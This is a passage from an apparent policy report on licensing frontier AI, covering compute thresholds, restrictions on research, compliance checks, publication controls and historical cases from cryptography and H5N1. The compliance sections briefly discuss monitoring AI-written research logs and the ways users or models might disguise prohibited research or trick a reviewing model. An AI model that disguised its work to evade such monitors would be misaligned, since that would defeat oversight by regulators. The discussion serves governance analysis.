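| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, by combined benchmark score | 6× (range 1× to 50×) | 2.6 years |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 1.1 to 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 2 years |

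The true rate could also be lower than any of these central figures. The 2024 estimate assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and Epoch AI reports an argument that correcting this assumption could make the estimated progress up to nine times slower. Similar figures also do not always confirm one another. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year, but one of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns inference. It is based on the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed level of performance, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed.

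Progress can also jump suddenly, which an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut compute needs 7.2-fold by itself. That is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate, and a regulator could have little warning of the next such invention. Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches to AI outside today's methods might need far fewer chips from the start.

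### How many chips does the research take?

A chip register would catch algorithm research as well as training if inventing better methods took thousands of chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested whether it does, using 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the best open-weight models of their time. Barnett added up the compute used in the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

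A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit on total compute at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s running at half speed could do in about 40 minutes. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation, because they were mainly ways to do the same arithmetic more efficiently. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, which divides a training run among many chips, was tested on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

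These results weaken the case for controlling chips alone. A laboratory could do half of this research without appearing on MIRI's register. Barnett concludes that limits on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments, secret work at closed laboratories and all training after pretraining, so the researchers used more compute than it shows. Excluding innovations that took almost no computation, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, which inspectors would have a fair chance of finding. But these trends come from researchers who had plenty of chips. Under a limit, they would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

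In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect more from chip controls. They trained small language models with and without various innovations and measured the savings in compute. Most of the changes they tested saved less than half the compute, and the changes together gave less than a tenfold gain. The exception was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which brought a benefit that grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

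They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, all the innovations they could account for gave a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. The transformer and a corrected balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At small scales, the whole decade's progress came to less than 100-fold.

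If this pattern holds, a limit on the size of training runs would also deny developers much of the benefit of new methods. It could stop them from recognising a good method, because one that works well at large scale may look ordinary in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

However, they extrapolate far beyond their experiments, the largest of which used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and those on LSTMs less than 10¹⁷. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales, but suggests that developers found large-scale methods because they were building ever larger models. Under a limit, they might look for and find methods that work well on a few chips.

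The finding also helps a licensing regime less than it helps a halt. Under a halt, nobody trains at the scales where such methods become useful, whereas licensed developers would keep training at those scales and discovering what works. An outsider who learned of a method could use it in a smaller run. Even a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the usual licensing threshold, is well above the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues calculated a gain of several thousandfold.

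Chip controls are more likely to hinder the testing of new methods than their invention. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites practitioners' reports that many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail in large ones. A hidden team with eight chips could therefore produce a list of promising methods without learning which work at the frontier. This would slow the team down, but a compute threshold would still not stay meaningful for long if even a few of the methods worked.

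### What Article VIII would restrict

Article VIII of the MIRI draft covers research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically cut the compute required;
- methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute thresholds;
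- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The two hardware items are included because better chips would weaken the controls on existing ones. A more efficient chip draws less power for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to hide.

A research controls division within the agreement's technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow as controlled research. The draft gives it no test for making that decision. The division could revise the definitions as the field changed and answer questions from researchers who were unsure how the rules applied to their work. Each government would monitor controlled research in its territory, share it with the division, and prevent banned research there.

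Research on specific applications is exempt if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". The draft mentions medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, and says states should encourage such work.

The ban on sharing is much broader. It covers funding, hosting, teaching and publishing banned research, as well as supplying chips for it. Scher and colleagues wrote it this way to stop anyone from escaping the ban by dividing a project among countries. They give the example of a company in one country that hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would be responsible for stopping the part in its own country. It is unclear how far a government could lawfully punish teaching or publication, especially in the United States.

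Article VIII is least clear about whether it covers improvements to training data. Epoch AI suspects that most recent software progress has come from better data, such as carefully filtered text and examples written by other models. Choosing the data is arguably part of a "method for training", but the article doesn't mention it. If the division read the article narrowly, developers could make large gains without working on a restricted algorithm. A broad reading would cover firms that mainly collect and clean text.

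A licensing authority would also have to make the scheme depend on who does the research. MIRI's categories depend only on the work itself, but under licensed closed development the state would want licensed companies to keep improving their methods. The same experiment might be controlled research at Halden and banned research at a company without a licence. The licence would then permit research as well as the training of large models, and universities would need some version of it to keep working on general-purpose AI.

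### Three borderline projects

Suppose a hospital group is training a model to find tumours in X-rays. One of its engineers invents a training procedure that reaches the same accuracy with a fifth of the compute, and it turns out to work just as well on language models. The project was exempt when it began because its purpose was medical, but its result probably falls under the first item in Article VIII, since a fivefold saving is about a year and a half of progress at the threefold rate. For such cases, Article IX of the draft requires each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing inadvertent discoveries. The engineer could presumably still use the procedure on X-rays, but the group might have to leave it out of its scientific paper. Engineers who expect this might avoid testing their procedures on language models.

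Suppose three universities want to train a climate model together. None has enough chips, so they set out to develop a way to train it over ordinary internet connections. Climate modelling is one of the draft's examples of permitted work, but training across scattered sites is one of its main concerns. The division could allow the model and restrict the method, or ask the universities to use a single monitored data centre. The second option seems better because it gives them their model without creating a technique that would undermine the limits on connections between chips.

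The third project is a start-up's attempt to halve the cost of running Kimi K3. The work involves no training, and the first item in Article VIII mentions only training, so a lawyer might advise the start-up to go ahead. But the drafters' commentary says the ban must also cover advances in inference. More efficient inference lets the same chips run more copies of a model, which matters a great deal if the copies are doing AI research. Because the article and its commentary differ, the start-up would need a ruling before it hired anyone.

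These cases are difficult because the exemption depends on a project's purpose, while the danger comes from what other people could do with the result, which researchers often cannot predict. If the division reviewed only doubtful projects, it would miss the hospital's discovery. Reviewing every project would require it to read a large part of all computer science research.

### Checking compliance

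Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with research limits, grouped by what they target. Most have been used in some other field, though several need more technical work before anyone could rely on them. Scher uses "restricted research" only for work that an agreement prohibits, whereas the MIRI draft also uses the term for controlled research.

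Eight of them are meant to uncover or deter secret projects. They include whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, lie detectors and sting operations. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most useful, and suggests rewarding informants as the American securities regulator does. It pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A country could also offer asylum to an informant's family. Lie detectors are much less promising, since scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening.

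A small research project leaves few traces. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s. Even when investigators have a suspect, they may struggle to gain access. Under the MIRI draft, a challenge inspection requires the consensus of the executive council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no state has ever requested one.

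Another 12 mechanisms apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. Inspectors could work full time at these organisations, as they do at American nuclear plants. Companies could register research plans in advance, keep records, submit results before publication and have several employees certify that nobody is doing prohibited work. Scher's first choice is to have an AI system read all of a company's code and experiment logs. The system would report only suspected violations, so human inspectors would see few trade secrets.

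These measures work only on what the organisation reveals. A company could keep a second set of code on a machine that the inspectors never see, and a researcher can work out an idea on paper at home. With automated review, inspectors must also be sure that it runs every time and that nobody can trick the reviewing model. The extra burden might be tolerable for Halden, which would already have inspectors checking its training runs, but it would be much heavier for a university department.

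Five more mechanisms would monitor or restrict what declared chips do. Inspectors could examine the code for large training runs, look for research in the prompts and answers of running models, check training data, search for patterns typical of experiments, or allow chips to run only approved models. Reviewing code is probably the most valuable. A secret team that invents something on a few hidden chips will eventually want a large cluster to make full use of it, and the declared clusters are the obvious place to find one. If the team's code contains an unfamiliar method, inspectors can ask where it came from.

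All five fail on chips the authorities have not found. Limiting chips to approved models also resembles the digital locks that film and music companies put on their products, and Scher concedes these locks have a poor record.

The last three mechanisms are meant to keep dangerous knowledge and models from spreading. They would stop companies from building AI that can do AI research, prevent such models from leaking, and protect existing methods and data. Scher acknowledges that this is prevention rather than verification. It can delay a secret project but cannot show that none exists, and company security is unlikely to keep out a determined state. One suggestion is to limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data, which would be a drastic change for an industry that sells coding assistants and would not affect models already in use.

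### How many people would the limits cover?

Scher and colleagues give several counts, and the right one depends on how broadly a government defines the research:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees at top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
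| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is partly a guess. The contributor lists for six leading models add up to 2,708 people, and the drafters nearly doubled this to allow for companies that publish none. In the later catalogue, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate.

Which methods are practical depends on the size of the group. An agency with a modest staff could interview 5,000 people once a year, since that is 20 each working day. Interviewing everyone who attends the top conferences would mean 280 a day. Article IX would also have governments track where these researchers work. A friendlier precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they had less reason to sell their skills.

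Most researchers would probably obey a ban. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Progress would fall by less than effort, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's results. In the growth model that Tadepalli uses, the speed of progress varies with research effort raised to a power λ, which is at most 1. If λ were 0.5, cutting effort to a tenth would leave progress at about a third of its former speed, and the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 13 years instead of 4.2. This delay would help a regulator substantially, but a threshold that was never revised would still fail eventually.

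### When AI systems do the research

Interviews and employment records are useful only while people do most of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Tadepalli notes that the company sorted its research into 378 kinds of task but published only overall shares, so outsiders cannot check which tasks its models have taken over.

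Independent tests support this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on its newer tasks with checkable answers. The figure in March 2025 was about an hour. A model that can do a few days' programming on its own can take over much of the work of testing a research question, though it cannot necessarily choose a good one.

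The first consequence for an enforcer is that a secret project needs fewer people. At present, such a project has to recruit from a small group of people whose absence others might notice, and any recruit could become a whistleblower. With a capable enough model, it needs little more than the weights and some chips. A group could run Kimi K3 continuously on a cluster too small to appear on MIRI's register, though it would have to split the chips between running the model and testing the model's ideas, which would limit how much it could do. Scher regards hidden data centres as the hardest problem in verifying research limits, and automation makes them more useful to their owners.

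Automation also makes some monitoring easier. People reasonably object to software that records everything they type at work, but far fewer would object to a complete log of what a model writes. A developer can search such logs automatically for signs of prohibited research, and a licence could require this at every registered site. But users or models might disguise the work, for example by presenting an experiment on training methods as an ordinary programming exercise.

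Licensed developers raise a different problem, because their models may speed up research without more chips or staff. Tadepalli calculates whether this speedup could become self-sustaining. First, the share of research tasks that AI can do must grow quickly enough. Second, each doubling of total research effort must at least double the work that AI can do with a given amount of compute. If the gain is smaller, each round of improvement supports less research than the next round requires, and progress slows.

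Tadepalli estimates the second condition by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. On a logarithmic scale these are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, which gives a ratio of 1.07, just above the 1.0 required. The equivalent ratio for the first condition is 3.45. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that included the uncertainty in every input. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of runaway progress, because the data are too poor to support such an estimate. The model also leaves out the compute needed to run experiments and train new models, and a shortage of compute for either could stop the process.

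If progress became self-sustaining, a licence based on the number of chips would no longer limit how fast a developer advanced. The regulator would have to set conditions on how much research Halden delegates to its models, and check compliance by examining what the models write. Power meters and network monitors would be little help, because a model designing a new training method puts much the same load on the chips as one writing software for a customer.

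## What would control of publication involve?

A closed regime would also need rules on what leaves the company. A regulator can use logs and power meters to see what a developer is working on, but these tools can't stop an employee from posting a paper about it. A developer could publish its weights, training code or papers, its engineers could pass on what they know, and its models could make discoveries in other fields. A ban would work differently for each.

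### What a developer could publish

Weights are the most valuable of these. A ban on releasing them would be the easiest publication rule to enforce, because few companies have frontier weights and an open release usually shows who broke the rule. The ban would miss stolen copies, models that rivals distil from Halden's outputs, and weights already in circulation, such as Kimi K3's.

Licensed closed development in its strict form would ban releases completely, but a regulator could choose a milder rule. It could allow a release once people can already download an equally capable model, much as the AI Diffusion Rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. Or it could delay a release by, say, a year, while software makers fix the flaws the model can find and the developer watches how customers misuse the closed version.

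Training code is the software that feeds data to the chips, divides the work among them and restarts the run when a chip fails. If it is kept secret, a rival needs months of engineering to write its own. But much of Halden's code would suit only Halden's data centre, good open-source versions of many parts already exist, and AI models can now write a large share of the rest.

A paper describes a method and gives evidence that it works. The evidence may be more valuable than the description, because so many ideas succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones. A ban on papers would keep that evidence from people who cannot afford the large experiment, but it would not hide that a product exists. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, but the announcement showed competitors that some method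 of training such a model worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on mathematics and coding tests, and published both the weights and the training method.

Engineers also know much that they don't write down, such as which data sources are worthless and what a training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong. They share this knowledge when they change jobs or talk at conferences. A publication ban would miss nearly all of it, so a regulator would have to rely on any vetting and employment rules in the licence.

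The last category is discoveries made with a finished model. If Halden's model finds a flaw in a widely used encryption method, the danger comes from the flaw and has little to do with how Halden trained the model. Keeping the flaw secret would prevent criminals from exploiting it immediately, but another developer with an equally capable model could still find it by asking the same question.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

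Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer because every copy was on machines it controlled. A downloaded copy of a model works without the developer, so the developer cannot withdraw it or fix faults found later.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers only. About a week later, someone posted them for public download, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove the copies.

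Suppose 10,000 people download a model, the government orders them to delete it, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, and a single remaining copy is enough to supply everybody again.

A regulator can later reverse a decision to refuse the release of open weights, but it cannot undo a release it wrongly permitted. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence of safety for open weights than for a closed product. Whether it justifies permanent secrecy depends on how long the danger lasts. A model's ability to find software flaws becomes less threatening once defenders have used similar models to fix them, but help with making a biological weapon may stay dangerous for decades, even after much better models have appeared.

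### Six instruments

Governments have six main ways to keep research from the public. They differ in who decides and in what a researcher can do about a bad decision.

| Instrument | Who decides | Procedure | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary withholding | Author or developer | Delays, edits or drops a publication, sometimes at an official's request | None needed, since the author can still publish |
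| Condition on funding | Funding agency | Grant requires notice or approval before publication | Within the agency, or the researcher refuses the money |
| Patent secrecy order | Head of a defence or other designated agency | Agency reads the patent application and has the Patent Office impose secrecy | Commerce secretary; separate claim for compensation |
| Export licence | Commerce Department, with other agencies | Exporter applies before sharing controlled technology with foreigners | Senior Commerce official |
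| Compulsory pre-publication review | Reviewing agency | Author submits the manuscript and waits | Usually a higher official, then a court |
| Classification | Official with classification authority | Official marks the information and limits it to cleared people | Interagency panel |

Voluntary withholding is quick and raises few legal problems, but only people who agree with it will do it. Conditions on funding bind anyone who takes the money. They suit biology, where governments pay for much of the research, better than frontier AI, where private investors pay for much of it and a condition on grants would mostly affect universities.

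Patent secrecy orders already apply to private inventors who have never worked for the government. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent and faces up to two years in prison.

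The inventor may appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation, but the House Committee on Government Operations found these protections weak in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). It concluded that the Patent Office could not challenge an agency's opinion and that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate. Inventors had filed only 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders its patent board had requested. The department had settled eight and denied ten. Orders could also remain in force after the need for secrecy had ended. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, but the order on its patent application lasted until February 1975.

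As the committee noted, an inventor can avoid the system by publishing without a patent. Halden could avoid it even more easily by keeping its methods as trade secrets. Secrecy orders would therefore cover few important AI methods, mainly those that inventors had chosen to disclose to the government.

Export rules have a wider reach because they cover technology as well as goods, including technology shared with a foreigner inside the United States. But they exclude published information and fundamental research. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, provided the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The rules also exclude a manuscript that an author sends to a foreign journal or co-author, intending to make it public. A university group can thus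 publish a new training method without a licence, even if the Commerce Department controls private transfers of the same technology.

The exemption depends on the researchers' intention to publish, so a developer whose licence required secrecy would lose it. If Commerce controlled a training method, Halden might need a licence before its American engineers could explain the method to a Canadian colleague. Export law would make secretive companies more secretive without restricting open publication. But officials have sometimes used it against open research too. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how the government used export rules to restrict academic research presented at open scientific meetings in the United States, on the grounds that foreigners could hear it.

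Compulsory pre-publication review would close that gap, but it would require every author to get the government's approval before publishing. Current and former American intelligence officers already submit their writing for such review because they agreed to it when they took the job. No American law imposes it on private researchers in general, and a law that did would face the presumption against prior restraint, which Daniel Bernstein invoked in the 1990s against export controls on encryption code.

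Reviewing papers would require relatively few staff. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received more than 20,000 papers in 2025, and about 22 officials working full time for a year could spend two hours on each. Judging which papers matter would be harder. A reviewer could easily pass the hospital's X-ray procedure without seeing its use for language models. Short delays would also achieve little. At the threefold yearly rate of progress, delaying a typical improvement by 30 days would hold back a saving of about 10%, and delaying it by six months would hold back a factor of about 1.7.

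Classification gives the government the most control over publication, but it applies to the least material. President Carter's 1978 order on classified information, which the House committee quotes, barred officials from classifying private research that used no classified information "until and unless the government acquires a proprietary interest in the product". The 2009 order likewise covers information that the government owns, controls or pays for. Nuclear research is the main exception, because Congress passed a separate law for it. Officials could therefore classify Halden's training methods only if they had a contract with Halden, a licence that gave them control of the methods, or a new statute.

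### The cryptographers and the NSA

American academics began to publish serious work on cryptography in the mid-1970s. Until then governments had done most of the work in the field, and in the United States that meant the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes codes for the government and breaks those of other countries. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a public line. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT produced RSA, a practical encryption system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

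In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineering society sponsoring a cryptography session at Cornell University that autumn. He warned that authors who presented their work there might break the export rules on weapons. The letter didn't mention the NSA, which later said that Meyer had acted alone. The session went ahead, but Hellman gave the talks that two students had planned to give, on the advice of Stanford's lawyers. MIT delayed mailing the RSA paper for several months, although thousands of people had asked for it.

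The government soon used a stronger instrument, the patent secrecy order. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) recounts that six months later the Patent Office ordered him not to disclose the principles of the invention to anyone except federal agents. The university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months. A group of inventors in Seattle got a similar order for a voice scrambler that same spring and didn't get it lifted until the autumn.

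The next dispute was over funding. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* describes the surprise in August 1980 when *The New York Times* reported that the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of mathematics, had blocked money for research on codes. The NSA wanted to fund the work itself. Adleman, whose grant was at stake, refused the agency's money because he feared it would come with secrecy conditions. The White House eventually settled the dispute by letting both agencies fund cryptography.

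By then Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, was looking for an agreement with the universities. The American Council on Education brought together a Public Cryptography Study Group of academics and an NSA lawyer, which reported in February 1981. *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (reprinted in Denning, 1981) recommended that the NSA invite authors to send in manuscripts, review them promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as secrecy allowed. If an author disagreed, a committee of two members chosen by the NSA and three chosen by the president's science adviser would give advice, but the author could still publish. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented and argued against any restraint on private research.

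The NSA adopted voluntary review, and many cryptographers took part. Compliance was good partly because the agency objected to few papers and the delay was short for most authors.

The scheme worked badly when the NSA did want to stop a publication. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by Ralph Merkle on two new ciphers. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But copies had already gone to reviewers who had made no such promise, and one of them gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it on an internet discussion group. Merkle published the ciphers formally the next year.

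Secrecy orders failed in the same way. In January 1987 the Patent Office imposed one on three researchers at Israel's Weizmann Institute, who had invented a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. They had already lectured on it in several countries. The government withdrew the order within days.

When many capable people are working on the same problem, stopping one paper mainly changes who gets the credit. Even perfect secrecy would have given the NSA a delay of only a few years. British government cryptographers had found the main ideas behind RSA by 1973 and kept them secret until 1997, but the MIT group worked them out independently by 1977.

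### The H5N1 papers

The best-known attempt to redact a scientific paper involved research on bird flu. By 2011 the H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from person to person. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups.

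Fouchier described the results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka had submitted one to *Nature*. The American government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts with no power over journals. On 20 December officials announced the board's unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work.

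Both journals held the papers. *Science* wanted the government to find a way to give the missing details to flu researchers and public health officials who needed them. Nobody managed to build such a system. Someone would have had to decide which of several hundred laboratories around the world could be trusted, and American freedom of information and export laws complicated any arrangement run by the government. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, which ended up lasting a year.

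In February, a World Health Organization meeting of experts concluded that redaction was impractical and favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their manuscripts. Fouchier's new version made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died of it, contrary to what many people had assumed from earlier accounts. The biosecurity board met again at the end of March and voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and by 12 votes to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result.

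The Dutch government also held that sending Fouchier's revised manuscript to *Science* was an export of sensitive technology, which required a licence. Fouchier threatened to send it without one, then applied under protest and received the licence in late April. A Dutch court later agreed that the paper had needed a licence, because it went beyond the basic research that European rules exempt. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the licence had been necessary.

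*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, 134 and 185 days after the advice to redact. Compliance until then was almost complete. It helped that there were only two papers, that the laboratories depended on public grants, and that two editors could stop publication in the journals that mattered.

No full manuscript is known to have reached the public during those months, although co-authors, referees and board members all had copies. But the central finding had been public since Malta, and a specialist who knew that a few mutations were enough would have had a good idea where to start. The delay gave officials time to write a new policy on risky research, which the government issued on the day the board reconvened. The delay was not designed to keep the methods secret for long, and it did not do so.

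An AI regulator would find publication harder to control. AI researchers post papers online themselves, often months before a journal or conference accepts them, so no editor can hold them back. A programmer can also often try a new training method the same afternoon, whereas a laboratory needs skill, equipment and live virus to repeat Fouchier's experiment.

### What AI companies hold back now

The leading American companies already withhold most of what a closed regime would keep secret. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, training data and compute. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave none of these and did not describe the training method, citing both competition and safety. Other companies followed. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

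The same companies still publish safety tests, research on how models work internally, and many results in mathematics and science. They withhold whatever would help a competitor build the next model, and this information overlaps heavily with what a regulator would restrict. But several Chinese developers publish detailed accounts of their methods, so readers can still learn a good deal about how to train large models.

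### The cryptographic results of 2026

Companies had less practice deciding what to do when a model discovered something dangerous in another field. They had to decide this for cryptography in 2026, because models became good enough to find weaknesses that specialists had missed.

Anthropic published its early results openly on 28 July. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how Mythos recovered working signing keys for HAWK-256, a small version of a proposed digital signature scheme, in a few hours on one server. Mythos also improved the best attack on a weakened form of AES, a standard cipher. Neither result threatened a system in use, since HAWK was only a candidate for a standard and the AES attack covered only seven of the cipher's ten rounds.

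In November Anthropic had a more delicate result about lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. It sent the work to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published it on 30 November. The same day, the reviewers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new quantum attack was important in theory but useless against current standards. Even against the smallest versions, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

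Official bodies could check the published work and quickly reassure people. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the research did not threaten post-quantum cryptography (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). NIST (2026), the American standards agency, announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. This was voluntary pre-publication review by independent experts, and it took two weeks.

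The other findings stayed secret. On 2 December the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency (CISA) said in a statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named no algorithm and saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they wanted a faster move to post-quantum systems.

A day later Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers. He said the NCSC had heard of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not identify the algorithms, and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. In its own statement, the NCSC urged organisations to act on its existing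 timetable.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also strengthened safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

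The difference in treatment makes sense. The July and November results gave attackers nothing they could use, while publishing a practical attack on encryption in daily use would have given criminals a way to break it before anyone could replace it. Security researchers routinely delay publishing a software flaw until the maker has fixed it. A software fix may take weeks, but this one requires replacing the encryption methods in systems all over the world. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The British timetable sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

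Part of the secret was out within hours. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, compared the NSA's new advice with its old advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), posted the same day, he concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Others published hints from their own contacts. Soghoian collects these in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) and complains that the public had to rely on them because NIST had not said which algorithms were affected. Valsorda's inference may be wrong, and nobody has published the attack itself. But the agencies could hardly tell people which systems to replace without suggesting which were weak.

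How long the method stays secret depends on who else is looking for it. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third with similar models could do the same, especially now that it knows roughly where to look. Both companies endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The government may want more control over the next finding. A Reuters report, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), cited two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's pause had reportedly begun in October. The agency was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work, limits on what commercial users could do, and a "first look" at significant findings.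 *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency disputed accounts that it had asked for a pause. Two days earlier, on a podcast, OpenAI's Sam Altman had defended the government's right to decide such matters.

A first look would resemble the review that cryptographers accepted in 1981, except that those cryptographers could publish even if the NSA objected. Clearances would be a much larger step. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. The NSA has shown its proposals to the companies but not to the public. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them, so researchers do not yet know where they could appeal a decision.

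## How was nuclear research controlled, and how far does the comparison hold?

Congress exempted nuclear research from the ordinary limits on classification because it feared that a leaked idea might help another country build an atomic bomb. The government later added licences for private companies and helped set up inspections abroad. Licensed closed development would also need secrecy, licences and inspections, and its supporters can point out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons more than 80 years after the first nuclear test. How far this record supports their case depends on which of the controls worked.

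### Physicists who withheld their own results

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, split uranium atoms with neutrons. Within a few months, physicists found that each split released two or three more neutrons. These could split other atoms in turn, and a fast enough chain reaction would make a bomb possible.

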